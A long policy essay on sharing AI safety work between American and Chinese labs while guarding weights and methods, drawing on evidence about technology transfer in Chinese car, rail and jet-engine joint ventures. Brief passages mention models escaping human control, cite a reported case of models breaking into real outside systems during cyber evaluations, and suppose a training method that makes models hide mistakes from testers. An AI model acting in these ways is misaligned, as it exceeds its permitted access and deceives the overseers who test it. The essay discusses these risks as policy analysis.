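# Protecting AI model weights while sharing safety work between American and Chinese labs

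## What could a rival gain from an AI lab, and what does safety collaboration involve?

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and they compete for customers and strategic advantage. They also face some of the same dangers, including models that help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape human control. Safety collaboration means exchanging research, tests or records of accidents to reduce those dangers. The main objection is that a competitor may also gain something it could not soon have worked out alone. Whether that happens depends on what a lab has and how easily each part can be transferred.

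### What a frontier model is made of

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. Its core is a file of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts repeatedly as the model processes enormous quantities of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divides a lab's secrets into two groups, the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware that go into them. Helen Toner heads a Georgetown University research center on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board. The table adds staff experience, which matters a good deal here.

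| Ingredient | What it consists of | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One file, several terabytes for a leading model | Copy the file, in minutes on a fast connection |
| Training methods | Model designs, training recipes, unpublished ideas | Read code and documents, or hear the idea in conversation |
| Training data | Scraped text, expert-written examples, ratings of answers, AI-generated text | Copy the files, or rebuild part of them by questioning the model |
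| Computing power | Specialized chips and the data centers around them | Buy, rent or smuggle the chips |
| Staff experience | Judgment about what works, memory of what failed | Hire the people or work beside them |

A model's weights are the obvious thing to steal because they combine the results of the lab's other work. RAND (2024), the American research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would avoid that expense and need only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. The size of the file gives some protection. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters, which is roughly its number of weights. At one byte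 each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could move that much data in under four minutes, but a security team would have a fair chance of noticing such a large transfer.

Training methods are much more compact than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found them scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some are short enough to be picked up from an overheard phone call. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of these compact ideas. A rival could copy an idea like this in seconds, and it may be worth more than stolen weights, which provide only one model, because a better method improves every model the rival trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance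 about every eight months.

A training recipe helps only a recipient with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. The ability to understand and use what one is shown is usually called absorptive capacity, and China's leading developers have plenty of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that public reports suggest the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, partly through methods of its own.

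Some of a laboratory's knowledge is never written down. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing at work, bases its definition of tacit knowledge on Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Such knowledge includes the reasons behind design decisions, the memory of past failures and unwritten rules of thumb. People learn it mainly by working alongside those who have it. An outsider with the recipe for a training run may still not know which warning signs an experienced engineer would act on.

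A rival can't gain computing power by attending a meeting. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the computing commitments of Anthropic, a leading American developer, at roughly $800 billion. Toner notes that even stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the factories that can make the chips, and one Taiwanese company runs most of those factories.

Know-how is decisive if a rival could not match the leader soon without it. Not everything on this list meets that standard, because a rival can find plenty of useful knowledge in published papers or rediscover it within weeks.

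### Distillation, closed models and open weights

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing its weights. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the same abilities. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and uses the answers as training data. Companies routinely distill their own models, and Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models this way. A developer needs only customer accounts to distill a competitor's model, and American companies accuse Chinese firms of doing so. Toner is firm that distillation cannot copy a whole model, although it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training. It is less clear how much distillation has helped. Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in the question because it sells models that rivals could distill, argued in July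 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

Most American frontier models are closed. Customers send requests over the internet and the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off an account. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The signatories of an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argue that open weights let many organizations build on advanced models and spare customers from depending on one supplier. Anthropic accepts much of that but worries that a developer can neither recall released weights nor easily monitor what people do with them.

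The two sides therefore have different things to lose in a safety collaboration. A closed American lab has weights to guard, while a Chinese lab that has published its weights no longer has reason to protect them but still has its training data, most of its methods and its staff's experience to protect.

### Where the two countries stand in December 2026

The strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American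 open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on how recently each model was released. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4 and has grown by a day every day since.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the broadcaster NDTV, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, reports a performance gap of around 3 percent, which is a difference in scores rather than time. In Raschka's data, a score gap of about 8 percent corresponds to those 93 days.

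A single figure can't describe how far Chinese labs lag behind American ones. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Two months later Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased systems. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes American companies holding systems well ahead of the public ones internally for months, so the true gap may be larger than any index can show.

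Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. An American lab that shares something with one Chinese partner therefore has to consider how many other Chinese developers might also obtain it.

### What the labs might exchange

Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended and to check that they do. One well-known result is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated highly. The technique can teach a model to respect certain values. It also makes the model far more useful, a by-product that researchers call a capability externality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that had learned the method before its publication could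 have improved every language model it trained afterward.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In 2024 the American and British government institutes for AI safety jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. To find out the worst a model could do, testers must first bring out its full ability through prompts, tools and extra training, which is called elicitation. Sharing a test can therefore mean sharing elicitation techniques. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that telling a model to "think step by step" once raised its performance on many tasks. Some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

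Incident data are records of harmful or unintended events involving AI systems, including near misses. In 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes tests that went wrong when its models broke into real outside systems. Any lab that runs such tests could use this warning, and it contains nothing about how to train a model.

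Labs and governments can do any of this work separately or jointly. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that agree on a goal and then work toward it separately. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed shared aims for AI without undertaking any joint project. They call joint work, such as the test of o1, "collaboration". The distinction matters for leakage because separate work can rely on published text alone, whereas joint work brings people and sometimes systems into contact, which is how tacit knowledge spreads.

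American and Chinese researchers write more papers together, including some on AI safety, than researchers from any other pair of countries. Their governments have collaborated far less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The dilemma

Sharing safety work can still speed up a rival. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which also let a driver go faster. An army or a power company will trust a more controllable model with more tasks. Chinese researchers would probably find most of the same techniques themselves in time, according to the commentary, but a lead of months could still matter if progress at the leading labs accelerates. The publicly visible gap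 between American and Chinese labs is already down to months, so the argument depends largely on whether that acceleration happens.

Keeping safety findings secret also carries risks. If an American lab discovers that a common training method leads models to hide mistakes from their testers, and tells nobody abroad, Chinese developers who use the method will keep building the same fault into their systems, which people anywhere can download. The same applies in reverse if a Chinese lab finds a fault first. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, but it holds that safety testing would have to include China to be effective.

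Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and Beijing replies that the United States wants to monopolize the industry, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Labs may still be able to share safety information while protecting their trade secrets. Toner lists the information that outsiders most need, including the results of risk tests and a developer's reasons for thinking its precautions sufficient, and observes that little of it overlaps with trade secrets. However, she had in mind disclosure to the American public, government and auditors, and disclosure to a Chinese competitor is a harder case.

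### Why compare safety work with joint ventures?

A joint venture is a company that two or more firms own together, here usually one foreign and one local. China has required foreign firms in certain industries to form joint ventures as a condition of entering its market, which economists call a quid pro quo policy. Bucknall and colleagues write that American ventures in China gave the foreign firms a foothold and access to talent, and significantly boosted China's technology industry, especially semiconductors. They also cite Microsoft Research Asia, a corporate laboratory with no local co-owner that opened in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a leading Chinese AI company. Knowledge also flowed out of China in 2015, when a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which advanced the whole field.

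Engineers from competing firms worked together for years in these ventures, so they help show which kinds of knowledge pass between people and which don't. The comparison with safety work is weakest when it comes to purpose. In many ventures, technology transfer was the point of the deal, at least for the local partner, and the foreign firm accepted it in return for sales. In safety work, any transfer would be a by-product, and both sides could design the exchange to keep it small. For that reason, the danger is probably smaller than the ventures suggest.

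An AI lab that gives a visitor the wrong kind of access to its servers could lose a finished model in an afternoon, whereas a car maker that lets a partner into one factory does not risk losing all its engineering that quickly. However, AI methods go out of date faster than engine designs, so a leak that would have mattered for a decade in manufacturing may matter for only a few months in AI.

Safety cooperation between hostile governments is closer in purpose to collaboration between American and Chinese labs than joint ventures are. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. But there are few such cases, and the governments involved had no product to sell. In joint ventures, commercial rivals work together, and their engineers decide day to day how much to explain.

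## How does know-how pass to a partner in a joint venture?

A foreign car maker that forms a joint venture in China shares know-how with the venture and, less willingly, with the Chinese company that co-owns it. The venture gets designs, machinery and training because it can't build good cars without them. The Chinese co-owner often has its own factories and brands, where it can use whatever it learns. Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *China’s Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology*, add that firms outside the partnership may also learn from the venture. Economists call knowledge that other firms pick up without buying it a spillover.

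The foreign firm wants the venture to succeed but gains nothing by teaching a competitor. Jiang and colleagues found that joint ventures were about 30 percent more productive than similar Chinese firms, while the ventures' Chinese parents had a smaller advantage. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that foreign firms tried to guard their intellectual property.

### China's quid pro quo policy

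General Motors (GM) introduced Chinese officials to the idea of a joint venture, according to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024). GM sent a delegation to China in October 1978, and its chief executive, Thomas Murphy, proposed a jointly owned company. China built only 2,600 passenger cars that year. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, liked the proposal, and joint ownership became a lasting part of Chinese industrial policy. GM's board vetoed the investment, and the company did not enter the Chinese market until 1997.

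The early car ventures taught the Chinese side little. American Motors formed the first one in Beijing in 1983, and Volkswagen followed in Shanghai a year later. Workers mostly assembled "knockdown kits", which contained every part of a car, so they didn't learn how to design or make the parts. Foreign makers could profit by shipping outdated models in pieces because China charged a tariff of around 250 percent on imported cars.

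In 1994 the Chinese government capped foreign ownership at 50 percent, required research centers, banned the kits and pushed ventures to buy parts locally. The foreign partner contributed know-how and existing product lines as its share of the capital, while the Chinese partner contributed factories and labor. Every Chinese partner in a car venture was state-owned, which gave the government a say in the main decisions.

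China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. WTO rules forbid governments from demanding technology in return for market access, and China dropped the joint-venture requirement in many industries but kept its cap on foreign ownership of car makers until 2022. The cap had no terms on technology, but it meant that every foreign car business had a local co-owner. In a survey for the American Chamber of Commerce's 2018 report, 21 percent of 434 companies in China said they had faced pressure to transfer technology, including 44 percent of those in aerospace. The Trump administration cited China's technology-transfer policy as a main reason for its 2018 tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods.

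### How knowledge leaves the venture

A foreign partner has the most control over what it shares through licenses and patents. It chooses what to license, sets the price and can sue a user who breaks the terms. In 2003 the American network company 3Com licensed technology to its joint venture with China's Huawei.

Staff are much harder to control. An engineer who has spent years in a venture knows how its production line runs and which problems took longest to solve, and takes that knowledge to their next employer. Much of it is tacit and isn't listed in any contract. China had few experienced car technicians before the ventures arrived, so the ventures trained many of the people domestic carmakers later hired.

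Know-how also spreads through suppliers. A parts maker that improves its brakes to satisfy a venture can sell the better brakes to the venture's competitors. The Chinese partner has a further advantage because it can see which suppliers the venture trusts.

Finally, a co-owner can learn by watching. Its managers take part in decisions about product development and purchasing, and they see how the factory works day to day. Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, also mention conversations at restaurants and industry conferences, as well as theft.

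### Measuring the spillover in Chinese cars

Bai and colleagues measured how far Chinese car makers took on their foreign partners' strengths between 2001 and 2014. In an earlier version of the study (Bai, Barwick and colleagues 2020, revised 2022), they count 23 joint ventures, 12 domestic makers that belonged to a venture but also built cars independently, and seven domestic makers with no foreign partner. The quality data come from J.D. Power, a market research firm that surveyed buyers of nearly every model made in China, with about 110 owners per model in 2014. Owners reported defects in nine areas, such as the engine and the seats, and rated their satisfaction in ten.

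A direct comparison of the two groups of domestic makers would prove little. If foreign firms had chosen the best Chinese companies as partners, those companies would have built better cars anyway. Bai and colleagues therefore looked at what each model was good at compared with its own general standard. For every model, year and quality dimension they calculated, in effect:

*relative strength = score − the model's overall level that year − the usual level for that dimension in that class of car that year*

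BMW's venture with the Chinese maker Brilliance, for example, built cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) did better on interiors. If know-how passed to the partners, Brilliance's own cars should have had relatively good engines and FAW's own cars relatively good interiors, even if one company made worse cars overall. The researchers formed 13,946 pairs of domestic and venture models from the same year. They then tested whether strengths matched more closely in the 723 pairs where the domestic maker co-owned the venture.

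The strengths did match more closely, though only among cars of the same class, such as compact sedans. When a venture's model scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher on some dimension, the partner's own models scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other domestic makers' models did. The figure was 0.087 in the 2022 version. So a little under a tenth of a venture's particular advantage showed up in its partner's cars. Two models from the same venture resembled each other about six times as strongly.

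This design subtracts each model's overall quality before making any comparison, which answers the objection that strong firms chose each other. But a Chinese company that was already good at engines might still have sought out a foreign partner that was good at engines. Bai and colleagues reply that the main ventures date from the 1980s and 1990s, when the Chinese partners made almost no passenger cars and had no such strengths to match. Chance and politics decided some of the pairings. In 1978 a Chinese minister traveled to Germany to court Daimler-Benz, noticed that most of the cars on the road were Volkswagens, and went to see Volkswagen instead.

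The timing also supports learning over selection. The resemblance appears only in ventures formed before 2000 and is clearest in partnerships more than ten years old. For ventures under five years old, the estimate is slightly negative but too imprecise to tell us much. If firms had paired up because they were already alike, they would have resembled each other from the start. The pattern is consistent with slow learning but isn't conclusive, because older ventures differ from newer ones in other ways too.

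Bai and colleagues checked several other explanations for the resemblance. It was stronger when partners were in the same province, but it also appeared when they were in different provinces. Buyers rarely considered a venture's car and its partner's car as alternatives, so the two companies were probably not designing for the same customers. The partners were not simply benefiting from a famous name either. In consumer surveys, 74 percent of respondents knew that BMW and Brilliance were partners and only 7 percent knew about Peugeot Citroën's venture with Changan, yet better-known partnerships showed no greater resemblance.

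### Staff and suppliers mattered more than patents

Patents explain almost none of the spillover. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licenses involving Chinese car makers between 2001 and 2019, only 27 came from a joint venture. These figures show that the Chinese partner rarely obtained technology from the venture by formal purchase. The records leave out licenses that a foreign parent granted to its own venture, so they don't show how the venture got its technology.

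The researchers collected the work histories of 52,898 people in the industry from LinkedIn's Chinese site. Of the workers who left a venture for a domestic maker, 27 percent went to the venture's own Chinese partner, compared with the 9 percent expected if moves were random. The 2022 version adds two findings that suggest learning. The resemblance was stronger where more of the people moving were engineers and other technical staff, and moves from domestic makers to ventures had no appreciable effect. A venture's model and its partner's model also shared 12 suppliers on average, compared with about five for unrelated pairs.

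The two versions of the study differ a good deal on how much each route explains.

| Result | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the partner's score when the venture's is one standard deviation higher | 0.087 standard deviations | 0.098 standard deviations |
| Share of the spillover that worker flows explain | Up to 54 percent, estimated alone | 34 percent, estimated together with suppliers |
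| Share of the spillover that shared suppliers explain | Up to 65 percent, estimated alone | 14 percent, estimated together with worker flows |
| Effect on the quality of partners' cars | 3.8 to 12.7 percent better, 2007 to 2014 | 8.3 percent of the total improvement, 2001 to 2014 |

The 2022 shares total 119 percent and can't be added together, because each comes from a separate calculation that leaves out the other route. A company that hires many of a venture's engineers probably buys from many of its suppliers too, so each calculation attributes some of one route's effect to the other. The supplier figure also covers only cars from 2012 to 2014 and uses a smaller estimate of the total spillover. The 2024 version includes both routes in one calculation, and together they account for about half of the spillover.

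Some of the other half may come from observation. The resemblance grew with the number of cars the venture had built but not with the partner's own output, which suggests that partners learned more from watching the venture than from practice in their own plants. All of this evidence is suggestive at best, because workers and suppliers were not assigned to firms at random, and a close relationship between two companies could increase both hiring and learning.

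### How much did the partners gain?

The partners' cars improved, but mostly for reasons other than know-how from the ventures. Their owners reported 498 problems per 100 cars in 2001 and 123 by 2014, a drop of 375. Venture models averaged 179 over the period. Bai and colleagues assume that a partner closes 9.8 percent of the gap between 498 and 179, which comes to 31 problems, or 8.3 percent of the improvement. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) kept that figure.

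The range in the 2022 version instead measures how much better the cars were in 2014 than they would have been if the extra learning had stopped in 2007. The low end counts only one round of learning, while the high end assumes that learning accumulates every year. The abstract gives 12.7 percent as the upper figure for partners' cars, but in the body of the paper that number applies to all domestic cars, and the partners' figure is 19.5 percent. Even under the high-end assumption, the partners' sales rose by only 3.9 percent.

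Domestic makers without a foreign partner also caught up. They had 348 problems per 100 cars in the first years of the data and 133 in 2014, only ten more than the partners had. Some of that progress may have come from the ventures, through staff and suppliers who served the whole industry. The study's design removes any benefit that reached all domestic makers equally, so the 8.3 percent measures only what co-ownership added, not the total effect of having foreign car makers in the country. It also leaves out savings in production costs.

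Estimates for the whole economy are larger. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, summarizes a 2023 working paper by Xiao Ma and Yiran Zhang, who modeled a China without quid pro quo policies. In their model, the country's stock of technology is about 27 percent lower and its economic output 2.9 percent lower. Their data cover more than 270,000 firms with foreign investors and count transfers of patents and licenses, which hardly figured in the car ventures. Their result depends heavily on how well the model describes a hypothetical China, whereas the car study compares real products. Still, it suggests that cars may be a poor guide to industries where more technology was transferred by contract.

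### Partners and outsiders across Chinese manufacturing

Jiang and colleagues studied joint ventures across Chinese manufacturing from 1998 to 2007. They matched the government's list of ventures and their parent companies to an annual survey of industrial firms and to patent records. Foreign investors chose partners that were larger and more productive than other Chinese firms, exported more and held more patents.

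The researchers allowed for this by comparing how each partner changed after the venture began with how firms that never had a foreign partner changed. The method works only if both groups were on the same path beforehand, and they showed no systematic difference in the seven years before a venture. Forming a venture raised the Chinese parent's productivity, meaning its output from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials, by 7.3 percent. Other versions of the calculation gave between 6 and 15 percent. Patent applications rose by about 5 percent.

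Partners of American firms gained nearly 13 percent, compared with 6 to 7 percent for partners of firms from elsewhere, though both estimates are imprecise. This fits the idea that companies at the technological frontier have more to teach.

Outside firms also benefited. Chinese companies were more productive in industries where joint ventures made a larger share of the sales, and these spillovers account for about 5 percent of the growth in average productivity over the period. After China joined the WTO, companies that sold parts and materials to ventures gained too. The evidence for outside firms is weaker than for partners, because it compares whole industries and many things changed in China around 2001. Jiang and colleagues tested tariff cuts and the sale of state-owned firms as alternative explanations, and neither changed the result much.

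Surprisingly, the spillovers to outside firms grew after 2001, just as China was relaxing the joint-venture rules. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WTO membership made China's policies more predictable, so foreign firms felt safe bringing better technology. Chinese industry had also become more advanced and better able to learn. Either way, forced sharing can't have been the main reason knowledge spread. In their 2019 account, spillovers from wholly foreign-owned factories, which had no local partner, were about as large as those from joint ventures. A company that turned down a Chinese partner but still built a factory in China would have kept less of its knowledge to itself than it might have hoped.

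### Why a firm may share too much

Foreign companies knew about these risks and formed the ventures anyway. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (Choi and Shin, 2025) argues that this decision could make sense for a company and still hurt its home country. An American firm that enters a venture gains access to the Chinese market and lower wages. But its partner becomes more productive and other Chinese firms learn from the partner, so every American company in the industry faces more competition. The firm that signed the deal bears only part of the resulting loss, so it has reason to share more technology than would be best for the United States as a whole.

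Choi and Shin estimate this with a model of the American and Chinese economies, fitted to company and patent data. A ban on new joint ventures from 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2 percent. Consumption would have fallen at first, as firms lost Chinese profits and cheap labor, and risen later as American companies kept their lead for longer and innovated more. The same ban starting in 2025 would lower welfare by 0.7 percent, because the technology gap had narrowed by then and there was less know-how left to leak, while the lost profits would still be substantial.

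They also find that even when the gap is wide, restricting ventures only in the industries with the largest gaps does more good than a complete ban, although it weakens firms' incentive to build a large lead. Another option is to make a firm compensate its American competitors for the damage. Firms would then form fewer ventures, and banning the remaining ones would make the country worse off.

The argument applies only partly to AI. A lab that worked with a Chinese partner could earn goodwill or market access while other American labs faced a stronger competitor, which is the same mismatch. But safety work also benefits other labs and the public. If a shared technique prevents an accident with a Chinese model, people everywhere are safer, including the customers of labs that shared nothing. A lab that counts only its own gains could therefore share too little as easily as too much.

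The result for 2025 gives limited support for openness in AI, even though the two countries are only months apart in that field. Choi and Shin measure welfare by consumption, whereas the people most worried about Chinese AI are thinking about military power and cyberattacks.

### NUMMI and absorptive capacity

Access to a partner's methods doesn't guarantee that a firm will learn them. In 1984 GM and Toyota opened NUMMI (New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc.), a jointly owned car plant in California. It used the Toyota Production System, a way of organizing a factory so that workers find and fix faults as they arise. GM's executives tried to spread the system to the company's other American plants, but after more than two decades they had largely failed, according to the 2022 version of the car study. The study cites NUMMI as a warning against assuming that firms always learn from joint ventures.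 Bai and colleagues mention cultural differences and a limited ability to absorb new knowledge as possible reasons for the failure.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who introduced the idea of absorptive capacity in a 1990 paper, argued that a firm can best use new knowledge in fields it already knows well. GM already knew how to make cars, so technical knowledge can't be all a firm needs to learn from a partner. Toyota's system also depended on habits that workers, managers and suppliers shared. A manager who returned from NUMMI to an ordinary GM plant would have understood the method but been unable to install it alone. A company also has to spread a lesson internally and change its routines to fit.

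Chinese car makers started with far less knowledge than GM but still learned something, usually after a decade or more. Besides seeing the factory, they hired the ventures' engineers and bought from the ventures' suppliers. Motivation may also have mattered. Wolfgang Keller, one of the economists behind the study of Chinese manufacturing, thought that Chinese companies "were more aggressive about trying to learn", according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Study Shows Big Benefits to Chinese Companies From Joint Ventures*. Keller also thought American complaints of technology "piracy" were exaggerated.

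It is hard to predict which partners will learn most. Jiang and colleagues expected the large, productive firms that foreign investors preferred to be best able to absorb know-how. In their later estimates, however, small, young, privately owned partners gained the most. Those firms may have had more room to improve, or may have found it easier to change how they worked.

An American lab that explains too much to one of China's leading AI developers can't count on that developer lacking the background knowledge to use what it learns. The NUMMI case is somewhat reassuring about working practices, such as how a large team manages a long training run and decides when to stop it. It is barely reassuring about a short algorithmic idea, which a competent engineer could test within days without reorganizing anything.

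## Which joint ventures gave away decisive know-how, and which kept it?

Chinese car makers took a decade or more to learn from their foreign partners. Chinese train makers started importing high-speed technology in 2004 and by 2015 had launched a 350-kilometer-per-hour train built to Chinese standards. Improvement alone doesn't show that a foreign company gave away decisive know-how, because its partner might have improved anyway. To judge that, we also need to know what the company held back, what its partner could do about ten years later, and whether someone else would have sold the partner the same know-how.

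### High-speed trains

Until 2004, Chinese factories could not produce trains that ran faster than 200 kilometers per hour, apart from early efforts such as the railway ministry's China Star. In January 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a plan to import foreign technology and use it to learn to build high-speed trains. *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't* (Chen and Tang, 2025) describes how the Ministry of Railways brought in four suppliers: Kawasaki of Japan, Siemens of Germany, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada.

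The suppliers withheld some of their know-how. Lin, Qin and Xie (2016), in *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation*, found that a typical contract covered blueprints, manufacturing instructions, training for engineers and joint work to adapt the train to Chinese conditions. It left out the design principles and the data supporting them. Chinese engineers learned how to build the trains but had to work out the reasons for the design themselves. Under Kawasaki's contract, the ministry bought 60 trains and CSR Sifang, a state-owned manufacturer in Qingdao, received technology worth 600 million yuan.

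The ministry was the only buyer of high-speed trains in China, and it refused to pay for them if it judged that the Chinese manufacturer had failed to acquire the technology. Siemens cut its price per train from 350 million yuan to 250 million and its technology fee from €390 million to €80 million. The State Council also required suppliers to pass on later improvements, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High-Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*.

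Lin and colleagues used patents to measure what followed. They compared cities where the two state-owned train makers had factories with other cities, before and after 2004, and compared the imported technologies with unrelated ones. Patent applications in the imported technologies rose by 42 percent in the cities with factories, beyond the trends elsewhere. The increase was still 20 percent when they excluded the train makers and the ministry's certified suppliers. They also repeated the calculation 100 times with randomly chosen technologies, and only three of those runs produced a significant rise. So the imports very probably encouraged invention, but patent counts don't measure how good the resulting trains were.

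The trains are better evidence. CSR Sifang started from a Kawasaki design for about 200 kilometers per hour and developed the CRH380A, which could exceed 300. China's two state-owned train makers later merged into one company, CRRC, which holds about 95 percent of the Chinese market. Chen and Tang report that China has exported high-speed rail equipment to more than 100 countries.

Kawasaki objected to those exports. Harada Takuma, who worked on the project for Kawasaki, told Fortune (*Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?*, 2013) that the license let China use the technology only at home. "We had a legal agreement; we felt safe," he said. Chinese applicants then sought international patents on train assemblies, hulls and suspension parts. China Economic Review's *China denies Japanese rail patent infringement claims* reports that Kawasaki's chairman threatened legal action if the applications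 broke the contracts, and that the railway ministry rejected the complaint.

Researchers also disagree about China's starting point. Lin and colleagues describe the imported technology as good for 250 kilometers per hour, while an article from the London School of Economics puts it below 200. On those figures, Chinese engineers achieved most of the increase to 350 themselves. But Chen and Tang count the Velaro, which Siemens designed for 320, among the imports. The claim of homegrown progress is therefore stronger for CSR Sifang, which began with the slower Kawasaki train, than for the industry as a whole.

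A protected home market also helped. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021) emphasizes heavy subsidies and purchasing rules that increasingly penalized foreign bids. These gave Chinese manufacturers the orders and money to keep improving what they had imported. But the foreign contracts still look decisive for the timing, because without them an industry with only a few early trains of its own probably could not have equipped a national network within a decade.

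### Passenger cars

The car ventures began 20 years before the rail contracts but transferred less of the most important know-how. Foreign makers supplied existing models, production lines and training, but mostly kept engine and transmission design to themselves. Much of the technology they installed was old. In *Foreign Technology in China's Automobile Industry*, Gallagher found that foreign firms had helped modernize the cars on Chinese roads, but that emissions and fuel-saving technology was still well behind European, Japanese and American levels.

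Chen and Tang call the first decade of China's 1994 car policy a "dismal failure". By 2004 Chinese manufacturers still could not design a new model independently. Foreign companies accounted for about 80 percent of China's engine output from 2004 to 2013. The quality gains that Bai and colleagues measured are compatible with this, because a car can be reliable and still use dated technology.

SAIC, the state-owned Shanghai partner of both Volkswagen and General Motors, had better partners to learn from than almost any other company. But it introduced its own brand, Roewe, only in 2006, and based the first Roewe on a design it had bought from the failing British maker Rover. The journalist Engen Tham cites research from the early 2010s that attributed 90 percent of SAIC's sales to its foreign joint ventures.

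Those sales may have been part of the problem. The economist Sabrina Howell found in 2018 that joint ventures could weaken Chinese car makers' own efforts to upgrade their technology. A company that collects half the profits from a popular Volkswagen has less reason to risk money on an engine of its own. This is consistent with the spillovers that Bai and colleagues measured, since a partner can pick up better habits from a venture and still invest too little in research.

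Foreign partners also had reasons to transfer know-how gradually. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) models a venture as a relationship that transfers know-how over many years. The more the companies value future profits relative to immediate ones, the more transfer they can sustain. The paper argues that this describes SAIC's venture with Volkswagen, and notes that some foreign companies had reservations about a complete transfer.

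BYD, by contrast, had been selling its own cars for years before it formed an electric-car venture with Daimler in 2010. When its chairman, Wang Chuanfu, proposed making electric cars, his colleagues called the idea ludicrous because the company knew nothing about cars, according to The Wire China's *Michael Dunne on China JVs and Electric Vehicle Startups* (2021). The company went ahead, starting with gasoline models. Warren Buffett's company invested about $250 million in 2008, and Chen and Tang now count BYD among the world's leaders in electric vehicles and batteries.

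An electric car has no conventional engine or gearbox, so BYD did not need much of the know-how that foreign makers had guarded. Its success also complicates Chen and Tang's argument that Chinese industries catch up only when one powerful agency coordinates them. The government promoted electric cars, and Wan Gang, a science minister, often gets credit for founding the industry, but no single buyer controlled the car market as the railway ministry controlled the train market.

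### The CFM jet engine

In the early 1970s the American company General Electric (GE) and Snecma, France's national engine maker, planned to develop an airliner engine together. GE wanted to base it on the core of an engine for the American B-1 bomber. The core consists of the compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine, as CFM International's *Success Built On Commitment* explains. These parts are the hardest to copy because they have to withstand the highest pressures and temperatures in the engine.

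The Nixon administration refused GE an export license in 1972. According to GE Aerospace's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, Treasury Secretary George Shultz objected that the license would give a foreign government critical technology years before the bomber entered service. American taxpayers had paid for that technology.

GE proposed a compromise the next year, which Flanigan summarized for Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs*. GE would export the core in late 1974 instead of 1973 and take charge of fitting the whole engine together. The most sensitive tests would take place in the United States. GE also offered the government $20,000 per engine sold, or about $80 million in total.

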